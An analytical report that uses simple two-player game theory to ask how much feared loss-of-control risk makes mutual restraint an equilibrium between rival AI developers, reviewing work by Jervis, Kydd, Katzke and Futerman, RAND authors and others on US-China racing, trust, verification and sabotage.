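# How much feared loss-of-control risk makes mutual restraint an equilibrium between AI rivals

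## The simplest race game and its two risk thresholds

An AI race is a competition between states or companies to be the first to build an artificial intelligence more powerful than any that exists. The winner may expect wealth, military superiority or lasting influence over how people use the technology. Such a race is unusual because it carries a danger of loss of control, in which an AI system escapes human direction and harms both the side that built it and its rival. A side that believes in this danger has a reason to hold back, but also a reason to continue, since its rival may not hold back.

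Economists and political scientists study problems like this with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. For two rivals, the question is how likely and how bad the disaster must seem for neither side to gain by abandoning mutual restraint. The simplest game that can answer it has two states, each with two choices.

Each state decides once, without seeing the other's decision, whether to build a powerful AI system or abstain. Restraint here means not building at all. Real developers can also choose how much care to take while they build, but that requires a different kind of model. Let G be the winner's gain, L the loser's loss and D the harm from disaster. All three are positive numbers, measured as changes from the outcome in which both states abstain, which is set to 0.

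A state that builds alone keeps control of its system with probability 1 − p and gains G. With probability p it loses control and suffers D. The abstaining state loses L if the builder keeps control and D if the builder loses it. If both build, disaster comes with probability q. Otherwise each has an even chance of finishing first, so each side's average payoff is (G − L)/2. The table gives one side's expected payoffs, and the rival's are symmetric.

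| | Rival abstains | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| Abstain | 0 | −(1 − p)L − pD |
| Build | (1 − p)G − pD | (1 − q)(G − L)/2 − qD |

The thresholds and percentages below are this report's own calculations from this table, unless the text names another source. The letters p and q stand for the risk a state fears, which may be far from the true risk.

The cell with the 0, where neither side builds, is easy to forget. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis 1978), a classic article on how states that want only safety come to threaten one another, reproduces part of a 1903 British army memorandum about a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. The memorandum compared a British line alone, a Russian line alone and both lines together, and favoured building. It left out the case in which neither side built, an omission that Jervis says strongly biased the analysis.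 An argument for racing has the same gap if it considers only what happens when the rival builds.

### Equilibrium and the three games

An equilibrium, or Nash equilibrium, is a pair of choices where neither side can gain by changing only its own choice. It need not be a good outcome for anybody. In the race game, mutual restraint is an equilibrium if abstaining is at least as good for each state as building when its rival abstains. Mutual racing is an equilibrium if building is at least as good for each state as abstaining when its rival builds. The game has two thresholds because either condition can hold without the other.

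In a prisoner's dilemma, building is each side's best choice whatever the other does, so mutual racing is the only equilibrium, even though both sides would prefer mutual restraint. In an assurance game, also known as a stag hunt or trust dilemma, each side does best by matching the other. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both equilibria, and both sides prefer restraint. In chicken, each side does best by doing the opposite of the other, so in any equilibrium where neither side randomizes, one builds and the other abstains. If abstaining is best whatever the rival does, there is no dilemma to solve.

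The same payoff table produces all of these when its numbers change. The following examples use G = 1 and D = 10, so disaster is ten times as bad as victory is good. These values are for illustration, and nobody has measured them.

| One side's payoff | Prisoner's dilemma (p = q = 5%, L = 1) | Assurance game (p = q = 20%, L = 1) | Chicken (p = 7%, q = 13.5%, L = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both abstain | 0 | 0 | 0 |
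| Build alone | 0.45 | −1.2 | 0.23 |
| Both build | −0.5 | −2 | −0.92 |
| Abstain alone | −1.45 | −2.8 | −0.70 |

At a feared risk of 5%, a state is better off building alone than abstaining with its rival, and better off racing than abstaining while its rival races. At 20%, building alone is worse than joint abstention, but abstaining alone is still the worst result. In the chicken example, the worst result is a joint race.

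The stag hunt takes its name from a story by Rousseau, which Jervis uses to describe states that would all like to leave things as they are. A group of men can trap a stag if they all keep their posts. If one leaves to chase a rabbit, he eats a little and the others eat nothing. They all prefer stag to rabbit, but a man who doubts that his neighbour will stay will chase the rabbit himself. Jervis contrasts this with the prisoner's dilemma, in which a player has an offensive motive to defect as well as a defensive one, because he gains by exploiting someone who cooperates. The restraint threshold in the AI race is the point where fear of disaster removes the offensive motive.

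### The restraint threshold

Suppose that both states are abstaining and one of them thinks about building. It would be giving up a certain 0 in return for (1 − p)G − pD. It has nothing to gain from the exchange when pD is at least (1 − p)G, which is to say when

p ≥ G/(G + D).

With G = 1 and D = 10, the restraint threshold is 1/11, or 9.1%. The threshold depends only on the ratio of D to G. It is 50% if disaster is exactly as bad as victory is good, 10% if disaster is nine times as bad, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad. For restraint to be an equilibrium at a feared risk of p, disaster must seem at least (1 − p)/p times as bad as victory is good, which is three times at a risk of 25% and nineteen times at 5%.

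Each state in this calculation considers only its own payoff, not the other side's or humanity's. Grace (2026) makes the point without algebra in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, writing that going fast is not clearly good, even selfishly. The 2026 essay *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, by a philosophy teacher, derives the same threshold formula from a nearly identical game, as part of its argument that the US-China race is an assurance game.

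The loser's loss L is absent from the formula because a state that breaks mutual restraint is the only one building, and so cannot come second. The fear of losing, which people usually give as the reason for racing, is therefore no reason to start a race that nobody else has started, however large L is. It may well be a reason to race when a state knows or suspects that its rival has already started, and L returns below for both cases.

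The result depends on restraint meaning that nobody builds. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) model a different race between two countries in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, written for the research organisation RAND. Each country chooses between a baseline and an accelerated programme. Exactly one of them develops artificial general intelligence (AI that can substitute for human thought in most tasks that matter to the economy or the military) whatever they choose, so the fear of coming second matters even under mutual restraint. The country that comes first receives A and the other receives B, and if either accelerates, each loses c. A country that keeps to the baseline while its rival accelerates comes first with probability x, which is less than one half. Mutual restraint is stable when c exceeds (0.5 − x)(A − B). If x is 30%, for example, c has to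 be more than a fifth of the gap between A and B.

L also affects the restraint threshold if the rival can notice a breach in time and start building too. Suppose the rival does so with probability one half, and a second builder adds no further risk. The state that broke restraint now wins outright only half the time and otherwise faces an even race. With L = 1, that race has an expected value of zero before counting the risk of disaster, and the restraint threshold falls from 9.1% to 4.8%. With L = 3, the threshold falls to zero because the chance of provoking a race and losing it fully offsets the benefit of a head start. A heavy loss for the loser therefore supports restraint when rivals can detect breaches early. The 9.1% threshold comes from the basic game, in which the rival never detects a breach in time to respond.

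A more serious doubt concerns the size of G. One reader of *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* commented that winning might be as good as disaster is bad, or better, because the winner could use all the resources within reach to pursue its own values. The same reader added that, for an individual decision-maker, a quick success could mean the difference between dying of old age and living more or less indefinitely. The formula can include both considerations, but they raise the threshold considerably. If victory is ten times as good as disaster is bad, mutual restraint needs a feared risk of 91%. The threshold is low only for people who think that losing control would be far worse than winning would be good. Many do think so, and it is hard to see how extinction would not qualify, but the thresholds depend on that valuation as much as on any estimate of risk.

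The two states can have different values of p, G and D, and mutual restraint is an equilibrium only if both are past their own thresholds. Suppose one government fears a 20% risk and the other 5%, with G = 1 and D = 10 for each. The less worried government expects 0.45 from building alone, so it builds. Mutual restraint fails even though their average estimate of the risk, 12.5%, is above the 9.1% threshold. Whether the more worried government should then build too depends on how much a second builder adds to the danger.

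### The racing threshold

Suppose now that the rival is building. A state that abstains gets −(1 − p)L − pD, and one that joins in gets (1 − q)(G − L)/2 − qD. After some rearrangement, joining is at least as good as abstaining when

(q − p)(D − L) ≤ (1 − q)(G + L)/2.

The left side is the expected harm from joining the race, which is the extra risk from a second builder multiplied by how much worse a disaster is than an ordinary defeat. The right side is the expected benefit, which is an even chance of turning a defeat into a victory, provided that no disaster happens. The racing threshold is the feared risk above which the harm exceeds the benefit.

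If a second builder adds no risk, then q = p, and mutual racing remains an equilibrium at every p below 1. Even a government that puts the chance of disaster at 90% does better by joining a rival that is already racing, because abstaining would not reduce the risk. Under this assumption, greater fear can make mutual restraint an equilibrium, but only alongside mutual racing.

In *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, the assumption rests on the idea that the first superintelligence can defeat any later one or keep it from coming into existence, so only the winner's system matters. Abraham and colleagues reach the same result differently. In their game, one accelerating country imposes the full shared cost c on both, so a country whose rival accelerates bears c whatever it does. The cost therefore doesn't affect its choice, and mutual acceleration stays an equilibrium however large c is.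 They list this among the limitations of their model and note that the players' strategies would change if two accelerating countries were more dangerous than one.

Suppose instead that the two systems fail independently and that either failure is enough for disaster. Then q = 1 − (1 − p)², the extra risk is p(1 − p), and the chance of no disaster is (1 − p)². Putting these into the inequality and dividing by 1 − p leaves p(D − L) on the left and (1 − p)(G + L)/2 on the right. Racing stops being an equilibrium above

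p = (G + L)/(2D + G − L).

This holds as long as a government thinks a catastrophe for everyone is worse than losing to its rival. A government that thinks losing is at least as bad will race at any risk below 100%.

| Loser's loss (G = 1, D = 10) | Restraint threshold | Racing threshold, independent failures | Game between the two thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| L = 0 | 9.1% | 4.8% | Chicken |
| L = 1 | 9.1% | 10% | Assurance game |
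| L = 3 | 9.1% | 22% | Assurance game |

Changing L leaves the restraint threshold where it was but moves the racing threshold a long way. At L = 3, restraint and racing are both stable when the feared risk is between 9.1% and 22%, so whichever one the two sides are already in will persist. Above 22%, only restraint is stable. If the feared risk is instead fixed at 10%, disaster has to be nine times as bad as victory is good for restraint to become stable, and 21 times as bad for racing to become unstable when L = 3.

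When L = 0, the order of the thresholds is reversed, and between 4.8% and 9.1% exactly one side builds. (Below 2.4%, both sides prefer the race to mutual restraint, since neither minds losing and the danger is slight.) At a feared risk of 7%, the lone builder expects to gain 0.23, while the abstainer expects to lose 0.70, entirely because of the risk the builder chose to run. Each would rather be the builder. If neither can tell which will give way, the game has another equilibrium in which each builds with a probability of about 51%, so both build about a quarter of the time.

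Jervis describes how a game turns into chicken when mutual defection becomes bad enough that both sides rank it last. Each side then tries to make the other back down by convincing it that it faces a rival who will stand firm, and it can help to be irrevocably committed or to seem irrational. For AI, this means that more fear does not always make both rivals more restrained. Within this band, a state that persuades its rival that it will build regardless gets to build alone. With G = 1 and D = 10, chicken arises only if L is below about 0.83, so it is a danger among rivals who do not much mind losing to each other. That might describe two companies in one country better than two hostile powers.

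In the case between q = p and full independence, the loser's system can still cause a disaster, but only some of the time. Let k be the probability that a failure of the losing system causes a disaster even though the winner's system is safe. The racing threshold is the figure for full independence divided by k. With L = 1 and k = 1/2, it rises from 10% to 20%. With L = 3 and the same k, it rises from 22% to 44%, and if k is below 22%, racing is an equilibrium at every risk short of certainty. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* makes much the same point in a reply to a reader: if a loser's misaligned AI can still cause a disaster, restraint is the only equilibrium above some level of risk, and that level depends on how likely the loser's AI is to cause one.

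Haste could have the opposite effect. Suppose a state building alone works slowly and runs a 5% risk, but each system carries a 10% risk when both states hurry. The joint risk is then 19% if the failures are independent. With L = 1, a state whose rival is building gets −1.45 by abstaining and −1.9 by joining, so mutual racing is unstable. Mutual restraint is unstable too, because building alone still yields 0.45. The game is again chicken, this time between rivals who care a good deal about losing.

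This also settles the case of the two governments that fear risks of 20% and 5%. If a second builder adds no risk, the government that fears 20% follows the other into the race. If the systems fail independently and L = 1, its racing threshold is 10%, so it abstains even though the other government races.

### Required trust

In an assurance game, which arises past the restraint threshold, a state wants to abstain if its rival abstains and to build if its rival builds. It has to choose without knowing what its rival will do. Required trust is the lowest probability the state can assign to its rival abstaining and still prefer to abstain itself.

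Take q = p again, so that racing is always an equilibrium. A state can make two mistakes. It can abstain while the rival builds, in which case it forgoes

X = (1 − p)(G + L)/2,

the advantage of having joined the race. Or it can build while the rival abstains, in which case it has thrown away a safe 0 and is worse off by

Y = pD − (1 − p)G.

If the rival restrains itself with probability t, restraint is the better choice when tY is at least (1 − t)X. The minimum trust required, meaning the smallest such t, is therefore X/(X + Y).

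For example, if L = 1 and p = 20%, then X = 0.8 and Y = 1.2, so the trust threshold is 40%. At that level of trust, abstaining yields 0 with probability 0.4 and −2.8 with probability 0.6, an average of −1.68. Building yields −1.2 with probability 0.4 and −2 with probability 0.6, which also averages −1.68.

| Feared risk (G = 1, D = 10, q = p) | L = 0 | L = 1 | L = 3 | L = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
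| 10% | 82% | 90% | 95% | 98% |
| 20% | 25% | 40% | 57% | 79% |
| 30% | 13% | 23% | 38% | 63% |
| 50% | 5% | 10% | 18% | 38% |

Mutual restraint becomes an equilibrium at a feared risk of 9.1%, but a state just above that threshold will build on even a slight suspicion that its rival will. At a feared risk of 10%, for example, a state should abstain if L = 1 only when it is at least 90% sure that its rival will abstain too. A state that has no idea what its rival will do, and so gives restraint an even chance, abstains when the feared risk is above about 17% if L = 1, or about 23% if L = 3. These figures may be more useful than 9.1% for two states that cannot check on each other.

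The loser's loss, L, has its full effect here. At a feared risk of 20%, required trust rises from 40% to 57% when L goes from 1 to 3, and to 79% when losing is as bad as disaster. Jervis holds that the fear of being exploited is the strongest driver of the security dilemma, and his version of the stag hunt explains why. A man who will starve if he eats nothing that day is likely to chase a rabbit instead of helping to catch the stag, even if he really prefers venison and trusts his companions. He ranks the outcomes in the same order as a well-fed hunter, but he needs far more assurance before he will hunt the stag.

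According to Jervis, the early dispute over the hydrogen bomb was partly about L. Opponents of a crash programme thought the American margin of safety was wide enough that a Soviet lead would not endanger the country. Advocates thought a Soviet lead would make catastrophe almost certain. The two sides could have disagreed about whether to build even if they had agreed on the chance that the Soviets would hold back.

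Restraint requires much less trust if a second builder adds to the danger. With L = 3, a feared risk of 20% and independent failures, joining a race in progress yields −4.24, hardly better than the −4.4 from staying out. The required trust is then 12%, compared with 57% if the second builder adds no risk. Whether one failed system is as dangerous as two is therefore among the most important facts about the race, and it is a technical matter that diplomacy cannot change.

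Trust in this sense is a belief about what the rival will do, whereas the political scientist Andrew Kydd uses the word for a belief about what the rival wants. In his sense, to trust a state is to believe that it would rather return cooperation than exploit it. The difference matters because a rival may build for either of two reasons. Its feared risk may be below its own restraint threshold, so that it prefers to build, or it may prefer mutual restraint but build because it doubts the other side. Suppose that both governments fear a risk of 10%, with L = 1, and that each sees a 15% chance that the other is unworried and will build regardless. Each can then be at most 85% sure that the other will hold back. Both need to be 90% sure, so both build, even though restraint was an equilibrium and both wanted it. At a feared risk of 20%, they would need to be only 40% sure, and the same doubt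 would not prevent restraint.

Jervis argues that inspection can ease the dilemma when each side would cooperate if it expected the other to. He also argues that a series of small exchanges is safer than one large one, since each side can see whether the other has kept its word before risking much. He grants that even perfect inspection can't guarantee that a state won't change its mind later. In the game, inspection raises a state's trust, and small steps lower the L it stands to lose at any one moment.

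Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, works out when a state can earn trust by its own conduct. The state must send a costly signal, a gesture that an untrustworthy state would be unwilling to make. His central result is that trustworthy players can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation. Halting a project before the rival does might serve as such a signal, though L would grow with every month of the halt. Yoder and Haynes (2020) tested Kydd's model of the security dilemma in laboratory experiments and reported strong support.

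## The dispute over American and Chinese payoffs

A costly signal can reassure a rival only if both sides would rather keep mutual restraint than build alone. Writers disagree about whether the United States and China both have this preference. Some describe their race as a prisoner's dilemma, and others as an assurance game, in which each would build only for fear that the other will. They mostly agree on the game theory but disagree about its inputs: the value of victory (G), the loss from defeat (L), the harm from disaster (D), and the risk of disaster with a lone builder (p) and in a joint race (q). They also mean different things by restraint, which matters as much.

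The National Institute for Public Policy, an American defence think tank, takes the bleaker view of China. NIPP (2026) argues that members of the Chinese Communist Party would make sure that nobody in China obeyed limits on AI. It adds that China, which is behind in foundation models and the hardware to run them, gains by slowing everyone else down while it speeds up. In terms of the basic game, this view puts China below its restraint threshold, so American restraint would only give it the lead. NIPP cites German conduct under the Treaty of Versailles and Soviet conduct under nuclear arms control as precedents. Neither involved a weapon that might escape its owner, so they are weak evidence about how a state would act if it feared its own system. A country that is behind has more to gain from secretly breaking a freeze that keeps it behind, but it is also more likely to lose an open race.

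### States that put survival first

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue against the proposal that the United States should race to build artificial superintelligence before China does, through a crash programme like the Manhattan Project. Artificial superintelligence is AI that far exceeds people at nearly every cognitive task. They start from the assumptions of people who want to race and try to show that those same assumptions undermine the case for racing. They take no position on how likely such a system is to escape control.

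A racer has to believe that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, enough to overcome a rival's nuclear deterrent. If the advantage built up slowly, other states could keep pace, or see it coming and interfere. The racer also has to believe that states understand this and put their own survival first, a view that political scientists call defensive realism. If China did not grasp the stakes, it would not be racing, and there would be no need to beat it.

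If all of this is true, China would see an American project close to success as a threat to its existence, and might prefer a limited attack on American data centres or chip factories to permanent subjection. Katzke and Futerman consider three reasons China might not attack. China might not realise what superintelligence means, but then it would not be racing. The United States might hide the project, but its energy use, buildings and supply chains would be hard to hide. Or China might hold off because it expects to win, but that requires a race so close that neither side has time to spare for safety. Espionage makes the problem worse, because China keeps up if it can steal American research and has more reason to attack if it can't.

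In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers commissioned with RAND, Sarah Kreps argues that accelerating AI development could enhance strategic stability. If she is right, building alone carries a smaller risk of war than Katzke and Futerman think, though the danger of losing control remains.

The assumption of a decisive advantage raises both D and p. If a system that can overpower a great power's armed forces escapes, it threatens the survival of the state that built it, so D is as large as it can be. p rises because a decisive system would have to outclass every other advanced AI of its day as well as every army. That suggests capabilities would be rising very fast, perhaps because AI was doing the research, and methods of control that worked on weaker systems might fail before anyone could replace them. Competition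 would also draw people and money away from work on control.

Even if the system stayed under control, whoever ran it, whether a company, a project leader or part of the security establishment, would have the same overwhelming advantage over other Americans that the United States had over China. That could endanger liberal democracy, so if the purpose of winning is to protect it, G is smaller than it looks.

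The argument applies only to governments that expect a decisive military advantage. A government that wants faster growth or a general lead in technology has less to fear from coming second and gives its rivals less reason to attack. Katzke and Futerman accept this and say a government can pursue a general technological lead without racing to superintelligence. But such a government might still build a dangerous system through small commercial steps.

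Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is an assurance game. Their payoff matrix gives each side 10 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 2 and a lone cooperator gets 0. (The printed matrix fits their description only if the second player's payoff comes first in each cell.) A state that puts the chance of its rival's restraint at t expects 10t from cooperating and 2t + (1 − t) from defecting, so it does better by cooperating if t is above about 11%. They infer that verification could be far from perfect. They add that their analysis would hold even if states only mildly preferred mutual restraint. Mutual restraint would still be an equilibrium in that case, but the trust required would rise steeply. If mutual cooperation were worth 3 instead of 10, a state would need to be 50% sure of its rival's restraint, and if it were worth 2.1, 91% sure.

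Katzke and Futerman adopt a realist view, on which falling under a rival's power and perishing with everyone else are both worst cases, so L = D. A state that wants only safety also has little to gain from conquest, so G is close to zero. Setting G = 0, L = D = 10 and p = q = 80% in the basic game, then adding 10 to every payoff, gives exactly their matrix.

With G = 0, mutual restraint is an equilibrium if states fear any risk of disaster at all. With L = D, mutual racing is also an equilibrium unless they think disaster is certain. The argument is therefore right that survival-minded states are in an assurance game at any feared risk between zero and certainty. However, its low figure for required trust depends on the 80% risk. On the same assumptions, required trust is (1 − p)/(1 + p), or 33% at a feared risk of 50%, 67% at 20% and 82% at 10%. The 80% could include the risks of war and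 political collapse as well as loss of control, but Katzke and Futerman don't argue for any figure of that size.

One of the paper's examples assumes a lower risk. The United States is about to finish a superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. If it stops, it sees a 20% chance that China will build one, an outcome it considers as bad as losing control, so it builds. With these figures, it would have to be at least 90% sure of Chinese restraint before it stopped, compared with the 11% implied by the matrix.

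Setting G to zero is also questionable. Even a state that cared only about survival might gain from victory, since it would no longer face a rival's nuclear weapons. Some advocates of racing want more than that. Katzke and Futerman quote Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, on a military superiority that leads to an "eternal 1991". If G is positive, mutual restraint again requires a minimum level of fear of losing control.

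When restraint requires a high level of trust, much of that trust has to come from inspection. Katzke and Futerman expect a superintelligence project to be easy to tell apart from civilian AI, because it would need the largest data centres, which other states can observe from outside. But AI systems improve gradually and each generation finds commercial uses, so it may be hard to say which project is the forbidden one. A government could also hide its chips in a factory that already uses a lot of power. Katzke and Futerman concede that control would become harder if developers could spread training across many sites or do it with much less computing power.

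### How much winning is worth

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, reach an assurance game by a different route. They start with the payoffs they attribute to advocates of racing, which form a prisoner's dilemma, and revise them step by step. The required trust in the last column follows from their numbers but is only illustrative, because they ask readers to focus on the order of the payoffs, not their size.

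| Stage of the argument | Neither races | Race alone | Both race | Refrain alone | Required trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The racing view | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 | No amount is enough |
| A joint race is more dangerous | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 | No amount is enough |
| Winning is worth less | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 100% |
| Cooperation is worth more | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 33% |

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum first argue that solving alignment, the problem of making AI act as its designers intend, would remove only one of several risks. Advocates of racing often hope that technical research will solve it. But someone could still misuse an aligned AI to seize power, rivals could start a war to stop it from being built, and a rapid series of shocks could break down social institutions. People might also gradually hand over power to AI systems under competitive pressure.

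Racing would also weaken the research. Tests for dangerous capabilities are of little use if a developer is under too much competitive pressure to stop when a test gives a bad result. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to learn from each generation of systems before the next one replaces it.

For these reasons they lower the payoff of a joint race from 2 to 1. This amounts to raising q in the basic game, and it leaves the prisoner's dilemma in place, because the danger of a joint race doesn't affect the payoffs when one state refrains. Its rival still gets 4 by racing and 3 by refraining. Much of what they say about haste also applies to a state racing alone, so they could have lowered the payoff of 4 on the same grounds.

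Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also question the prize for winning the race, since they think mastery over rivals may require a lead of many steps, rather than one. Racers tend to imagine that AI will give its owner that mastery once it reaches a certain level of capability. Military strength also depends on large numbers of weapons, and robotics may advance too slowly for AI to produce them quickly.

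A long lead would be hard to keep in any case. Followers can train systems on the leader's outputs or steal its model. On a five-level security scale, where only the highest level withstands the most determined attacks by powerful states, AI companies were judged to be at about level two or three in 2025. A state falling badly behind could also sabotage the leader's data centres or attack them with missiles.

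Someone who favors racing could answer that AI may soon speed up AI research so much that a small lead quickly becomes a large one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that this acceleration would make loss of control more likely, and that an uncontrolled system gives no one an advantage. They accept that none of these points is conclusive, and they modestly lower the payoff of racing alone, from 4 to 3.

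This makes racing alone exactly as good as mutual restraint, and they write that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. It is still weakly dominant, however, because it does as well as refraining if the rival refrains and better if the rival races. Mutual restraint is now an equilibrium, but the slightest doubt that the rival will refrain would make racing the better choice.

If winning is worth less, losing should be less bad too. The paper notes in a footnote that defeat would be much less terrible if AI did not bring domination, but it leaves the payoff for refraining while the rival races at 0. Raising that payoff would have helped the paper's case, because in its final matrix a value above 1 would make restraint the best choice even against a rival that raced.

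Only the last revision produces an assurance game. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum raise the value of mutual restraint from 3 to 5 because rivals that cooperate could share safety research, verify each other's conduct and punish breaches. Deterrence might also buy time. Since the basic game measures every payoff relative to mutual restraint, this change lowers G and raises L and D. But the extra value comes largely from institutions that do not yet exist, so two states that merely happened not to race would not receive it. The final matrix therefore describes states whose agreement is already working, and the previous matrix comes closer to describing states that have yet to make one.

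They leave open whether a state that is certain its rival will race should race too. One reason is that extinction may be much worse than a rival's domination, a possibility they set aside when choosing their payoffs. The racing threshold in the basic game addresses this question, and the answer depends on how much risk a second racer adds. They consider such certainty unrealistic. Writing in 2025, they saw no race under way and warned that a country that started one could cause the Chinese effort it feared.

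### If somebody builds AGI anyway

Both of these works compare the race with a world in which nobody races. The RAND model by Abraham and colleagues does not include that outcome, because one country develops AGI either way. Abraham and colleagues use the words "prisoner's dilemma" in their title, but they do not claim that the United States and China are in one. That depends on whether the advantage of accelerating alone, (0.5 − x)(A − B), exceeds the shared cost c.

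To compare this with the basic game, let c = pD, where p is the feared risk and D is the harm from disaster, and let A − B, the gap between coming first and coming second, equal G + L. Mutual restraint is then stable if p exceeds (0.5 − x)(G + L)/D. Suppose that G = 1, D = 10 and a country that alone keeps to the slower pace still has a 30% chance of coming first (x = 0.3). The threshold is then 4% if L = 1, 8% if L = 3 and 22% if losing is as bad as disaster. Unlike in the basic game, the threshold depends on L, because a country that has agreed to go slowly can still lose.

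The size of A − B may differ between the two powers. Abraham and colleagues mention evidence that the United States may concentrate on developing the most advanced models and China on spreading their use through its economy. If China can get most of the benefit by adopting AI quickly, its B is close to its A and it has little to gain by accelerating. That is hard to reconcile with NIPP's account of Chinese interests.

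AGI may also take years to arrive, and countries will earn something from AI in the meantime. In an extension of the model the race runs in rounds. Let n be the probability that AGI does not arrive in a given round, in which case each country collects an interim return. The return is C if both keep to the baseline pace and F for a country that accelerates alone. If each country chooses one pace and keeps to it, mutual restraint is an equilibrium when

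((1 − n)/n) × [(0.5 − x)(A − B) − c] < C − F.

The term in square brackets is the temptation to accelerate in the one-shot game. If A − B = 10, x = 30% and c = 1, the term equals 1 and the one-shot game is a prisoner's dilemma. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, restraint is then stable as long as the slower pace earns over 0.11 more per round than accelerating alone. If the chance is 50%, the slower pace has to earn over 1 more per round.

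Abraham and colleagues list a low chance of arrival among the conditions that make cooperation easier. That is correct only if the slower pace earns more before AGI arrives. It may not, because a country that accelerates alone could well have better products to sell. If c = 3, the bracket is −1, and restraint can remain an equilibrium even though accelerating earns more in every round. With a 10% chance of arrival, F can exceed C by up to 0.11 before restraint fails, and with a 50% chance, by up to 1. So when countries fear disaster enough, a higher chance of arrival strengthens restraint, because commercial returns matter less relative to the danger.

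Countries can also watch each other and respond. Abraham and colleagues examine a strategy known as a grim trigger, in which both keep to the baseline until one accelerates and then both accelerate for good. If M is each country's interim return when both accelerate, their condition for cooperation can be written as

c + (n/(1 − n))(C − M) > (1 − n)(0.5 − x)(A − B) + n(F − M).

When the interim returns are all equal, this reduces to c > (1 − n)(0.5 − x)(A − B). A country that breaks the agreement gets a head start of only one round, which helps only if AGI arrives in that round. In the example with a 10% chance of arrival, the cost needed to sustain restraint falls from 2 to 0.2. A round is effectively the time a rival takes to notice a breach and respond, so faster detection could support restraint as much as a large increase in the fear of losing control.

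All of this depends on what governments believe about c, whatever its true size. The paper assumes that both countries have the same beliefs and concludes that cooperation requires both a shared view of the danger and a way to verify conduct. Without the shared view, the less worried government may accelerate, and the other will then follow, as it does in the basic game when a second builder adds no risk.

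### Sabotage as temptation and deterrent

Root, also writing for RAND, begins *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026) with a one-shot prisoner's dilemma in which the United States and China are each tempted to sabotage the other's work. Mutual cooperation brings the highest economic growth, but the dominant equilibrium is mutual sabotage. Root then adds repeated play, pre-emptive strikes and "wonder weapons" that might come with an AGI breakthrough, and finds that each makes competition and instability worse. Conditions that could support cooperation on nonproliferation appear only when he adds existential and systemic risks that accumulate from misuse, misalignment or proliferation.

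Repeated play can sustain restraint in the model by Abraham and colleagues, whereas Root finds that it intensifies rivalry. Wonder weapons and pre-emptive strikes might explain such differences, since the threat of future punishment deters less if a single strike could leave the rival unable to punish. Risk also accumulates over repeated play. If D is ten times G, a risk of 2% a year is well below the basic game's 9.1% threshold for restraint, but over five years it reaches 9.6%. A government would therefore build if it considered each year separately, but not if it considered the five years together.

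Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) think the threat of sabotage could itself keep the peace. They propose a system of deterrence called mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), in which rivals respond to any state's bid for sole dominance with preventive sabotage. According to IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, the argument assumes that China would rather sabotage an American project than lose its power to the United States, and that the United States would rather back down than risk a third world war. In other words, L is very large for China, and G is too small for the United States to justify a war. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a RAND researcher, objects that neither country could carry out the threat without using nuclear weapons.

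When sabotage is added to the basic game, it deters a lone builder only through the harm it does beyond stopping the project, such as wasted investment or a wider war. Suppose that sabotage stops the project with probability s and does no other harm. The builder's expected payoff falls from (1 − p)G − pD to (1 − s) times that amount, so building is still worthwhile if it was before. With G = 1, D = 10 and a feared risk of 5%, building alone is worth 0.45. If sabotage works half the time, each successful attack must do the builder at least 0.45 of further harm to deter it. If sabotage works one time in five, that harm must be at least 1.8, almost twice the value of victory. Sabotage that is unlikely to work therefore deters a builder only if it threatens serious damage.

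### Early detection and the cost of losing

Early detection is a less violent way to make cheating unattractive. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) studies AI chips with a built-in processor that can prove what the chip has done or block forbidden uses. An appendix contains a small model of whether an agreement based on such chips would last. In the model, two powers have signed the agreement, and each can comply or secretly cheat. Once one side detects a breach, both abandon the agreement and race.

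The agreement is worth 1 to each side. Winning the race is worth U(W), while losing it and catastrophe are both worth 0. P(doom) is the probability that a race ends in catastrophe, and P(W|D) is the probability that a state wins the race if it is the first to defect. Neither state gains by defecting when

U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W|D) < 1.

Aarne and Petrie set U(W), the value of winning, at 1.5 or less. A state that valued territory and resources proportionally would put it between 2 and 10, while one that was content with what it had would put it close to 1. They set P(doom) at 10% or more, based partly on a survey of AI researchers. With values of 1.5 and 10%, the agreement is stable if the first defector has less than a 74% chance of winning, and they think monitored chips could expose cheating fast enough to keep the chance below that. The result is sensitive to U(W). If winning is worth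 2, the limit falls to 56%, and P(doom) has to rise to about a third to bring it back to 75%.

Relative to mutual restraint, their numbers give G = 0.5 and L = D = 1, so disaster is only twice as bad as victory is good. The restraint threshold of the basic game is then 33%. Their inequality gives the same figure for a defector that is certain to win, which gains nothing if P(doom) is above 1 − 1/U(W). (The appendix states this condition as P(doom) > 1/U(W), which would be 67% and does not follow from the inequality.) At a feared risk of 10%, fear alone would not sustain the agreement, which lasts because a defector can't be sure of winning.

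The paper acknowledges that treating defeat as equal to catastrophe is unrealistic, since states would presumably rather be conquered by people than destroyed by AI. It says that correcting this could make defection more tempting in some cases. Making defeat more bearable has that effect: if losing is worth 0.5 instead of 0, the limit on the defector's chance of winning falls from 74% to 61%. But the correction could also make catastrophe worse. If losing stays at 0 and catastrophe is worth −3.5, even a state certain to win would gain nothing by defecting at a 10% risk. Catastrophe is then nine times as bad as victory is good, which is the ratio the basic game requires at that risk. Knowing that extinction is worse than defeat is therefore not enough to tell whether a correction would make defection more or less tempting.

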